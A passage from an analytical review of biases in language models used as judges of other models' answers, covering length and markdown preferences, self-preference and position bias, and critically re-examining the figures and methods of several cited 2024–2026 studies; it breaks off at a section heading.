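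LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational. It notes, for example, that a worked explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. It planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting directly.

The website later became LMArena and is now called Arena. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and to the positive or negative tone of an answer. Arena describes this analysis, too, as observational. Arena still publishes style-controlled results for text. A staff member updated the dataset after a user, andreferretti, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that it lacked Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the website showed in its top ten. Other leaderboards have also adopted the method, including the one in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

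### Two measurements of the same five judges

Measurements from 2026 seem to conflict, even for the same judges. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between length difference and verdict for all 21 judges they tested on MT-Bench, and concluded that length bias has become a minor concern under standard pairwise instructions. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found large preferences in some of the same models. Shi and colleagues' study of position bias is a different paper with the same main title.

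For 50 questions, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a base answer and an expanded version meant to elaborate without adding facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. In another 25 pairs, he cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. The table covers the five judges that appear in both studies. The last two columns show Soumik's results before he applied any remedy.

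| Judge | Correlation in Norman and colleagues | Preference for the longer version | Full answer preferred to cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | 100% |

The studies test judges in different ways. Answers that models write naturally differ in accuracy, detail and style as well as length, so a correlation across them combines the judge's preference for length with any link between length and quality. Padding an answer changes its length while ideally keeping its quality the same. Cutting an answer removes content along with words, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would get a perfect score in that test. The high scores in the last column therefore show that the judges do not generally favour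 brevity over completeness, but not whether they are responding to completeness or to length.

Soumik's figures are also less precise than they look. Llama's +0.44 means 22 more verdicts for the longer answer than the shorter one, which is unlikely to be chance. Claude's −0.12 means six more for the shorter answer, which would reach the usual threshold for significance only if the other 44 verdicts were all ties. Claude's score also rose above zero when prompts made it reason or apply a rubric, so −0.12 is weak evidence that it prefers short answers. The October 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested do penalise padding.

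In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the base answer. Soumik counts whichever version is longer, but in those pairs the longer version is the unpadded one. In the rest, the elaboration may sometimes have helped, because the base answers averaged only 64 words, compared with 178 for the expanded ones, and an explanation can be clearer without containing a new fact. No human raters checked whether the two versions were equally good.

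### What a correlation near zero can show

Norman and colleagues' result is surprising even if none of the judges has a length bias. If Llama's preference of +0.44 carried over to natural answers, the correlation would be roughly 0.35, assuming no ties and normally distributed length differences. Differences in quality would lower the correlation, but probably not to 0.001. Katoch and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, which accounts for the candidates' strengths, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08.

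The calculation itself may be responsible. Norman and colleagues define their measure as the correlation between the judge's verdict and the length of A minus the length of B. They don't state how they code verdicts as numbers, or whether "A" always means the answer shown first. This matters because they show every pair in both orders.

Suppose answer X is 100 words longer than answer Y and the judge picks X both times. The table shows two ways of recording this.

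| Order | First length minus second | Verdict recorded by position (first = +1) | Verdict recorded by answer (X = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | +100 | +1 | +1 |
| Y first | −100 | −1 | +1 |

If both columns are recorded by position, length and verdict change together and the correlation is 1. If length is recorded by position but the verdict is recorded by answer, the two rows cancel and the correlation is 0. This would happen for every consistent pair, however strongly the judge favoured longer answers.

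The size of the reported values fits such a mismatch. Across 2,391 comparisons, a judge whose verdicts were unrelated to length would typically show a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02, positive or negative, by chance. The median among the 21 judges is 0.003. With a mismatch, only pairs whose verdict changes with the order of the answers would contribute to the correlation. These pairs average about 10% of the total for the judges whose consistency Norman and colleagues measured, so typical correlations would be about 0.005 or less. The small values don't prove a mismatch, because all the judges read the same answers and their chance errors may be similar. The code, which Norman and colleagues plan to release, should show whether there is one.

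Soumik's paper contains the same kind of mistake. An earlier version recorded verdicts by position, although the longer answer was first in 34 pairs and second in 16. The revision corrects the scores but still lists among its main claims that every model preferred the shorter answer, which contradicts the new figures.

Even a correctly calculated zero could come from either a judge that ignores length or one that penalises length in a dataset where longer answers tend to be better. It also wouldn't establish a change over time. Norman and colleagues infer that sensitivity to length has fallen over two model generations, but the older judges in their own study, such as GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B, have values almost as low as the newest ones. They compare their results with those of an earlier paper, Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, which used a different test in which people and models judged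 deliberately flawed answers.

### Calling an answer verbose

A third study seems to show a much stronger length effect. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), three language models rated 2,500 answers from 25 models on five traits, including verbosity. The judges' verbosity ratings, averaged by model, had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Contreras treats the difference as verbosity bias.

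However, a judge can rate an answer as verbose without preferring it. A high verbosity rating may correctly describe a 600-word answer, and the judge may then mark that answer down for being too long. The correlation shows that the judges detect length. Calling a long answer verbose would be an error if the question needed that much detail, but all 25 models answered the same 20 prompts, so the models that wrote more probably did elaborate more.

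Noise in the human ratings may also explain much of the gap between people and judges. The human raters covered only 300 of the answers, and the reliability of their average verbosity ratings was 0.31. Ratings this noisy cannot be expected to correlate with anything at more than about √0.31 = 0.56. Dividing the human correlation of 0.44 by 0.56 corrects for this and gives 0.79, much closer to the judges' 0.87.

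Responsiveness, another of the five traits, covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request. It is closer to a judgment of quality, so ratings of it are better evidence of what judges reward. Across individual answers, the judges' ratings of responsiveness correlated with length, formatting and exclamation marks at no more than 0.16. That suggests style plays a small role, although rating one trait of a single answer is different from choosing the better of two answers.

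### Formatting with the content unchanged

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because an evaluator can change it without changing the content. Soumik gave the five judges markdown and plain-prose versions of the same answers, in both orders. The preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

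To find out whether people share this preference, Soumik and a volunteer each compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This suggests that most of the judges favor markdown more strongly than these two people did. Soumik says it confirms that the judges are biased, but two people are too few to represent readers in general, one of them designed the test, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. They also saw displayed headings and bullets, whereas a text-only judge receives the symbols that produce them.

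The preference also varied with the subject, which supports the opposing view. Claude always chose markdown for mathematics and factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose. Headings and lists are more useful in a technical explanation than in a story, so some of the preference may be a reasonable judgement about readability. But a judge that always chooses markdown for mathematics would decide between equally good answers by their formatting.

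### An experiment that would separate length from content

None of these studies varies useful content and length independently and also checks whether the changes help readers. Telling models at random to be brief or detailed, as Dubois and colleagues did, would not be enough, because a detailed answer usually contains more information. An experiment needs four versions of each answer. For the wine stain, they would be:

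| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Basic advice | Blot and soak | The same advice with padding |
| Basic advice and warning | Both, worded tightly | Both, worded more fully |

Judges would compare the versions in both orders, with ties allowed. Comparing the two basic versions would show how a judge responds to padding. Comparing the two long versions would show whether it notices the warning when length favors neither answer. Comparing the two versions with the warning would show whether it prefers fuller wording of the same advice. The experimenters could then repeat the comparisons with and without formatting.

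Separate groups of readers would each see one version and answer practical questions, such as whether the shirt can go in the dryer while the stain is still there. If readers of the longer version do no better, a judge that prefers it is rewarding length itself. If they make fewer mistakes, the length is part of the answer's quality, and setting the length term to zero would remove a real advantage.

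The test would have to be much larger than Soumik's. With 50 pairs and no ties, an experiment can reliably detect only a preference of about 70% to 30% or stronger. Detecting one of 55% to 45% takes nearly 800 pairs. The questions would also need to cover several subjects, since the value of formatting may differ between a proof and a poem.

Readers should also say which version they prefer, because they may like padding that doesn't help them. If they do, whether the judge's preference for padding is an error depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A leaderboard meant to predict which assistant people will choose should keep the preference, but one meant to measure how useful the answers are should remove it.

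## Whether judges favour their own answers or better ones

A judge that scores its own answers above those of other models may be biased towards them, or its answers may be better. A preference for longer answers is ambiguous in the same way, but evaluators can test for length bias by padding an answer without changing its content. They cannot do the same with authorship, because changing who wrote an answer also changes the text.

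To separate the two explanations, an evaluator needs an independent standard, such as a known correct solution or careful human ratings. The judge's excess on an answer is its rating minus the rating the answer deserves by that standard. A lenient judge has an excess on every answer, so the excess on other models' answers has to come off:

self-preference = (own rating − deserved rating) − (others' rating − deserved rating).

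In this made-up example, two models each answer a question and then judge both answers.

| | Answer by A | Answer by B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Judge B | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Independent standard | 8.0 | 6.5 |

Judge A is lenient, but its self-preference is 0. It looks biased because it scores its own answer 1.5 points above Judge B's, but it overrates both answers by the same 0.5 points. Judge B has a self-preference of 1 even though it ranks its own answer second, because it overrates that answer by 1 point and rates A's correctly.

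Zheng and colleagues compared LLM judges with human voters but could not determine whether the judges were biased towards their own answers. Later studies differ mainly in the standard they use to decide which answer is better.

### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then compared their own summaries with those by the other models and human writers. In separate prompts, each model had to identify its own summary. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time.

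The study had no human ratings of quality, but it found a sign of bias without them. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least one model overrates its own summaries. The totals in the study did exceed 100%. This could happen even if neither model recognises its own work, since a model that favours detail will both write detailed summaries and rate them highly.

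Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training articles, both became more than 90% accurate, and their self-preference rose roughly in line with their recognition. However, the same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels. The researchers read this as evidence that the training procedure did not create the link. But any such training could also change how confidently a model picks one of two options, which would shift its recognition and self-preference scores together. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

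A rival account needs no recognition at all. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favour text they find probable. The usual measure is perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th of n tokens, given everything before it. If every token had a probability of ½, the perplexity would be 2, and at ⅛ it would be 8. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity because it wrote them by picking probable tokens.

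Using votes from Chatbot Arena, Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the judges they could test chose low-perplexity answers more often than people did. For most of them, this tendency was about as strong whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. On this account, self-preference is a side effect of preferring familiar text, and another model's answer would benefit just as much if it were equally familiar.

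GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, was missing from that analysis because its token probabilities were unavailable. The evidence that it was biased at all is also weaker than it looks. GPT-4 agreed with voters in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases (94.5%) where they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 (42.4%) where they preferred the other answer. The bias score is the difference between these two rates, 0.52.

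But voters make mistakes, and they preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. When one side is usually better, mistaken votes make up a large share of the few votes against it. If voters chose the worse answer 5% of the time, regardless of the pair, a perfect judge would get a bias score of 0.37. If they did so 10% of the time, the score would be 0.78. The MT-Bench voters agreed with each other on 81% of votes without ties, the rate expected if each voter erred about 11% of the time. Voting errors alone could therefore produce a score as high as GPT-4's.

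### Job applications

The largest effects come from a study of hiring, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025). It used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. Several models wrote a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents. Each model then acted as a recruiter and chose between its own summary and either the human one or another model's.

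After controlling for quality, Xu and colleagues report that the major models have a bias of 67% to 82% against human summaries. Their regression measure is the chance that a judge picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the other one, so 82% would mean that it picks its own in 91% of pairs. In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, applicants who used the recruiter's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries. If applicants who wrote their own had a 20% chance, those who used the model would have a 25% to 32% chance.

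In comparisons between models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 69% over Llama 3.3 70B's and by 28% over GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference for their own. A judge that strongly prefers its own writing to a person's, but does not consistently prefer it to another model's, may favour the way language models write in general. Testing this would require judges to compare human summaries with a different model's, and that comparison is missing. If GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to human ones as strongly as it prefers its own, its bias against human applicants would be real but would not be self-preference.

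The controls for quality are also rough. The regression adjusts for features such as word count, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, none of which measures how well a summary presents the applicant. In a smaller check, 18 human raters each compared 30 pairs. The researchers told the models to stay within the middle half of human summary lengths, so about half of the human summaries were shorter or longer than the models' summaries were supposed to be.

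### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Questions with known answers provide a firmer standard. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of the same seven opponents on mathematics (MATH500), factual questions (MMLU) and programming (MBPP+). They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

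Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, and when they chose their own answers, those answers were usually correct. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B's answer was correct in 97% of the cases where it chose its own. But it also chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was the wrong one. Both figures can be high because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is the right one in 95 of 100 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in 94 of those 95 and in four of the other five. Then 94 of the 98 times it chooses its own answer, it is correct, even though it also chooses its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer is wrong.

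Chen and colleagues call the second figure harmful self-preference, and found that it tended to rise with the judge's ability. Soumik, by contrast, cites a 2026 study that found no strong link between a judge's ability and its self-preference. Even a high rate of defended mistakes doesn't show that authorship matters, because a judge that believes 91 is prime will pick an answer saying so whoever wrote it.

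Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by swapping the author. For each question that a judge got wrong, they replaced the judge's answer with a wrong answer from another model and kept the same opponent. If s is the probability that the judge votes for an answer over that opponent, the effect of authorship is

Δs = s(own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer).

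The table gives some of their results. The third column of figures is Δs, and the second can be calculated from the other two. XSUM is one of the sets of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-5 relabelled it, so "wrong" there means worse.

| Judge | Test | Votes for own wrong answer | Votes for others' wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
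| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 33.9% | 39.8% | −5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeds this baseline. That figure appears to be a plain average of the percentage changes for each judge and test. Some of those changes are reductions of more than 100%, meaning the judge ended up favouring other models' mistakes, and they offset the results for judges with a clear bias. For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, almost a third of the original preference remains, and for Llama 3.3 70B, more than a third. Some samples are also small, with only 20 wrong answers for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500.

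If the familiarity account is right, the baseline may remove too much. When another model makes the same mistake in similar words, its answer will also be familiar to the judge, so the subtraction cancels the preference that Wataoka and colleagues describe. The remainder is closer to a preference for the judge's own text in particular. The baseline can also remove too little when the substitute answers are worse than the judge's own, because it treats all wrong answers as equally wrong.

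The two studies disagree about whether reasoning before a verdict makes judges favour their own answers less. Chen and colleagues found that judges defended fewer of their mistakes when they reasoned first. Using the new baseline, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and reasoning sometimes increased Qwen models' preference for their own answers. Reasoning may help a judge find errors in any answer without reducing its bias towards its own.

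Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference on them against the verdicts of other models. Roytburg and colleagues reuse its data, in which the standard is the majority verdict of three unrelated models. More of the self-preference effect remains on these questions than on mathematics. But a majority verdict is a weaker standard than a correct answer, because the three models may share a preference that the judge lacks.

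### Checkable criteria

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether self-preference persists when the judge only has to check objective requirements, such as "use no commas". They used 12 judges and two benchmarks where a program can check every criterion. IFEval has simple writing instructions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with unit tests.

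They first compute a judge's overestimation rate, the share of failed criteria that it marks as met. Their measure of bias is

ratio = overestimation of own answers / average overestimation of unrelated models' answers.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and leniency towards everyone cancels out.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
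| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 has a ratio of 20, but it also judged 97% of the LiveCodeBench criteria correctly, and a ratio can be large because its denominator is small. A judge that wrongly passed 1% of other models' failed tests and 20% of its own would have a ratio of 20, but if it failed few tests, the extra credit would hardly change its score. The tests GPT-5 fails are also probably harder than those weaker models fail, and a bug it missed while writing the code is easy to miss again when judging. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after they control for difficulty and judge quality, but the ratios in the table compare failures on different tests. On IFEval, most of the 12 ratios are too uncertain to rule out a value of 1.

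On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a group of judges did, and the largest distortion for any model was about 10 points. A developer that used its own model as the judge could gain a lead of that size without improving an answer. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. It was also stronger on negative criteria, which describe a fault. HealthBench has no answer key either, so the study used a majority vote of five judges, one from each model family, as its standard.

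Pairwise comparison produced more self-preference than checklists or single-answer scoring. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can identify its own text more easily when it sees another model's beside it. Pairwise judging also magnifies slight preferences of any kind, so the result does not show that recognition is the cause.

### The effect of a name without the text

Source labels can separate the effect of who a judge thinks wrote an answer from the effect of the writing. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) added labels to summaries from two datasets. On one, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each switched to favouring whichever summary carried its own name. The labels had no clear effect on the other dataset or on Llama 2.

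Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as well. They gave ten models the same list of 200 one-sentence story elements, and each model chose 20 for a story, 30 times. The models wrote nothing, so no judge could respond to its own phrasing. Their choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model correctly half the time, against 10% by chance. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria.

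Without labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for each judge's severity and each model's quality, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. That analysis excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. Including them raised the average to 0.18 points, but a fuller statistical model of all ten judges, which let self-preference differ between them, found no significant average effect.

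Self-preference averaged zero across judges, but individual judges varied. In the fuller model, the estimated standard deviation between judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the criterion. If the standard deviation were 0.5 and the values were normally distributed, about a third of judges would favour or penalise their own selections by more than half a point.

In the second experiment, the researchers paired the judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally. They then told the judge, sometimes falsely, that each selection was its own or that it came from "another language model".

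| Actual source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points regardless of who had made the selection. The matching had already removed any difference between the rows, so the fact that they are almost identical is not evidence against self-preference. Six of the ten judges raised scores for the first label and lowered them for the second. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, GPT-5.5 only lowered them, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them with either label.

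The effect was smaller in a repeat with research proposals, where the label "your own" raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Chae and colleagues argue that their results count against the familiarity account, since each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. This is weak evidence, because they did not measure the probability each judge assigned to the selections, and every sentence came from a shared list. The label effect can't explain self-preference in ordinary blind evaluations unless the judge infers who wrote each answer. The effect matters most in systems that label a draft as the reviewing model's own.

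### Relatives and students of the judge

The size of the bias that remains after controlling for answer quality depends on the task as well as on the pairing of judge and candidate. Llama 3.3 70B favours its own mistakes on MMLU but not on MATH500, and Llama 4 Maverick rates itself too generously on code and too harshly on medical answers.

Pombal and colleagues also calculated their ratio for other models from the judge's family and found similar results. This would be expected if judges prefer familiar text, since related models often share training data and style. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) is designed to measure how much of the family preference familiarity accounts for. It records the probability each judge assigns to each answer, and no judge scores its own answers. However, when Soumik had five judges compare answers by Gemini and Claude, their preferences did not consistently follow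 their own families.

A candidate can also resemble a judge from another company. Developers often train models on a stronger model's answers, and the student may pick up its teacher's phrasing. If the teacher later acts as judge, it may favour the student, which is called preference leakage. Pombal and colleagues include such students in their definition of self-preference, but their family ratio counts them as unrelated models. Any favour the students receive would raise the ratio's denominator and make the bias look smaller.

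A clean test would train two copies of one model, one on judge A's answers and one on judge B's, and have both judges score both copies. Suppose A gives its student (the copy trained on its answers) 7.6 and B's student 7.2, while B gives A's student 7.3 and its own 7.5. A's student minus B's is then +0.4 in A's scores and −0.2 in B's. Any real difference in quality affects both figures equally, so subtracting the second from the first removes it. The result, 0.6 points, is the sum of the two judges' preferences for their own students. Outside such an experiment, an evaluator often cannot tell which candidates are a judge's students, because many developers don't disclose what they trained on.

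## Whether stronger judges or larger panels remove the errors

If the judging model causes a bias, a better model should show less of it, and judges with different faults should outvote one another's errors. If a cue in the answers or the task causes it, a better judge will still react to that cue, and panel members will tend to give the same wrong verdict. Researchers can test both predictions by sending identical prompts to many judges.

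### Twelve tests on old and new judges

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues gave fifteen judges twelve tests, nine from CALM and three of their own. Each judge received 13,251 edited prompts and two copies of each of the 972 originals. Seven judges are LLMs that write a short explanation and then a verdict. CALM used two of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, in 2024. The other five date from 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B. The remaining eight judges are typed decision models, mostly language models fine-tuned to return probabilities instead of text.

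The table shows the excess over plain repetition per 100 verdicts. The number in brackets is how many judges have a bias, which means an excess reliably above 5. The row on broken reasoning shows the number of flaws a judge overlooks.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five LLM judges of 2026 | Eight decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 (0) | 8 to 24 (8) |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 (0) | 3 to 27 (5) |
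| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 (0) | 2 to 21 (3) |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 (5) | 24 to 39 (8) |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 (3) | 8 to 18 (7) |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 (5) | 8 to 38 (7) |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 (0) | 0 to 10 (1) |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 (5) | 2 to 14 (3) |
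| Broken reasoning overlooked | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 (1) | 1 to 12 (1) |
| Note about an assistant's favourite food | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 (1) | 1 to 6 (0) |
| Note about an assistant's identity | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 (0) | 2 to 9 (1) |
| Neutral note ("software engineer") | 4 | 4 | −1 to 2 (0) | 2 to 5 (0) |

The results on answer order support the view that the judge is at fault. Both older judges favoured whichever answer came first, while the newer ones hardly reacted to order. Claims of majority support and famous names also had little effect on the newer judges.

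However, newer judges are no less biased overall than GPT-4o. Averaged over the twelve tests, the excess is 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the median judge of 2026. GPT-4o and the median 2026 judge each have a bias in four tests. Replacing GPT-4o with one of the newer judges would have removed most of the order bias but led to stronger reactions to citations and padding.

The padding bias also changed direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewards padding, so its accuracy rises from 86% to 95% when the better answer is padded. The five newer judges penalise it, and their accuracy falls. Developers may have trained newer models to avoid long-winded answers, which would explain the reversal, but the experiment tests only the judges' behaviour.

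Emotional tone affects the weakest judge less than it affects stronger ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the better answer in 87% of cases originally, and in 71% after that answer was edited to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. GPT-6.1 Sol went from 94% to 18%.

One explanation is that stronger judges detect a real loss of quality. Both answers in this test reach the correct result and differ mainly in clarity and coherence. In one item, the worse answer to an arithmetic problem about the price of a pen uses words such as "boom" and "dude". An emotional rewrite of the better answer may make it just as unsuitable. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they did not have people rate the rewritten answers. The result therefore shows that these rewrites still change newer judges' verdicts, but not that each change is a mistake.

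### Order bias in the decision models

All eight decision models are biased by order, although they are instructed to ignore it. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are based on Qwen3.8-27B, which is also one of the LLM judges. A claimed majority changes 6 of Qwen's verdicts per 100 beyond chance, compared with 26 for Perplexity Decider and 27 for Clef. This bias therefore depends on how developers turn a model into a judge as well as on the model they start with. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the extra training from that of the different request format or the lack of an explanation.

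The same comparison is less clear for order. Swapping the answers changes 13.9% of Clef's verdicts and 14.8% of Qwen's. Repeating an identical prompt changes none of Clef's verdicts but 9% of Qwen's, so the excess is 14 percentage points for Clef and 6 for Qwen. If noise and order affect the same close pairs, subtracting the noise also removes part of the order effect.

Measuring how much more often an answer wins when it is shown first than when it is shown second avoids this problem, because noise favours neither position. The difference is 6 to 8 points for Qwen, depending on which answer moves, and at most 2 points for the other four LLM judges of 2026. It is 36 to 42 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 22 for GPT-4o. Order bias has therefore nearly disappeared from four of the five 2026 judges.

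### Another 21 judges, with different results

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and found a much wider range. They define position bias as how far the first position's win rate is from one half, measured over pairs shown in both orders. On MT-Bench, it ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4, released only weeks before the tests, scores 0.083.

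Their bias figures probably give the full difference between the two positions' win rates, not the distance from one half that they describe. If a judge prefers the same answer in both orders, each position wins once, so only pairs with conflicting verdicts can move the win rate away from one half. Without ties, that distance can be at most half the share of conflicts. Qwen 3 8B has conflicts on 18.9% of pairs, which would limit its bias to 0.095, but its reported bias is twice that. The full difference can be as large as the share of conflicts but no larger. This fits the reported figures, none of which exceeds the judge's share of conflicts by more than 0.006.

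On that reading, GPT-5.4's 0.083 means that one position wins about 54% of comparisons and the other 46%, a gap close to Qwen3.8-27B's lean of 6 to 8 points in the October study. Claude Opus 4.6's 0.004 is close to the lean of the other newer judges.

The table shows eight of the judges. Norman and colleagues call their repeatability figure Krippendorff's alpha, but it matches the raw agreement between repeated runs that their other consistency figures imply. The repetition column therefore shows 100% minus that figure.

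| Judge | Position bias | Changed by a swap, MT-Bench | Changed on repetition, MT-Bench | Changed by a swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 4.6% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 4.1% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
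| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 4.2% | 2.2% |

For MT-Bench, subtracting the repetition column from the swap column gives a rough excess of 18 points for Qwen 3 8B and 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. For the eight judges released in 2026 with both figures, the excess is between −1 and 7 points, almost the same range that Lukassen and colleagues found. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from their different measures and from the older judges in the larger study.

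Differences in setup may explain some of the rest. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the hidden reasoning that some models do before answering. GPT-5.4 had none, while GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned at low effort in October. Norman and colleagues had predicted a bias below 0.05 for three models built to reason, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro met the prediction. Because they suppressed reasoning, they did not test whether it removes the bias. A judge can also have little order bias without hidden reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran without it and leaned by no more than a point, though it did write a short explanation before its verdict. MT-Bench also allows ties, unlike the October tests, so a move from a win to a tie counts as a changed verdict.

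### Repeatable judges and hard questions

Qwen 3 8B is the most repeatable judge in the table and also the most biased. Norman and colleagues call this combination a paradox, but it would be expected of a judge with a firm preference for one position. Six of the eight decision models also repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts in the October study, and order biased all of them. By contrast, a swap changes 18.1% of MiniMax M2.7's verdicts, but the changes favour the two positions almost equally and most of them probably come from noise. Its bias is therefore only 0.020, which would make it look steady to an evaluator who checked nothing else.

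Harder questions make some judges less consistent and others slightly more consistent. JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, is difficult for weak judges. The share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped is at least 1.5 times as high on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench for ten of the 17 judges in the published table, although the paper's text counts seven of 16. Llama 3.3 70B's share more than triples. The share falls slightly for GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

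These results make sense if difficulty depends on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 agree with about 96% of JudgeBench's labels, excluding ties, so most pairs have a clear winner for them. MT-Bench's preference questions may include more pairs that they find close. Llama agrees with only 66% of the JudgeBench labels and has to guess more often, so the order of the answers can affect more of its verdicts. A stronger judge can therefore reduce a task-level problem on the same task.

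### What a model upgrade buys

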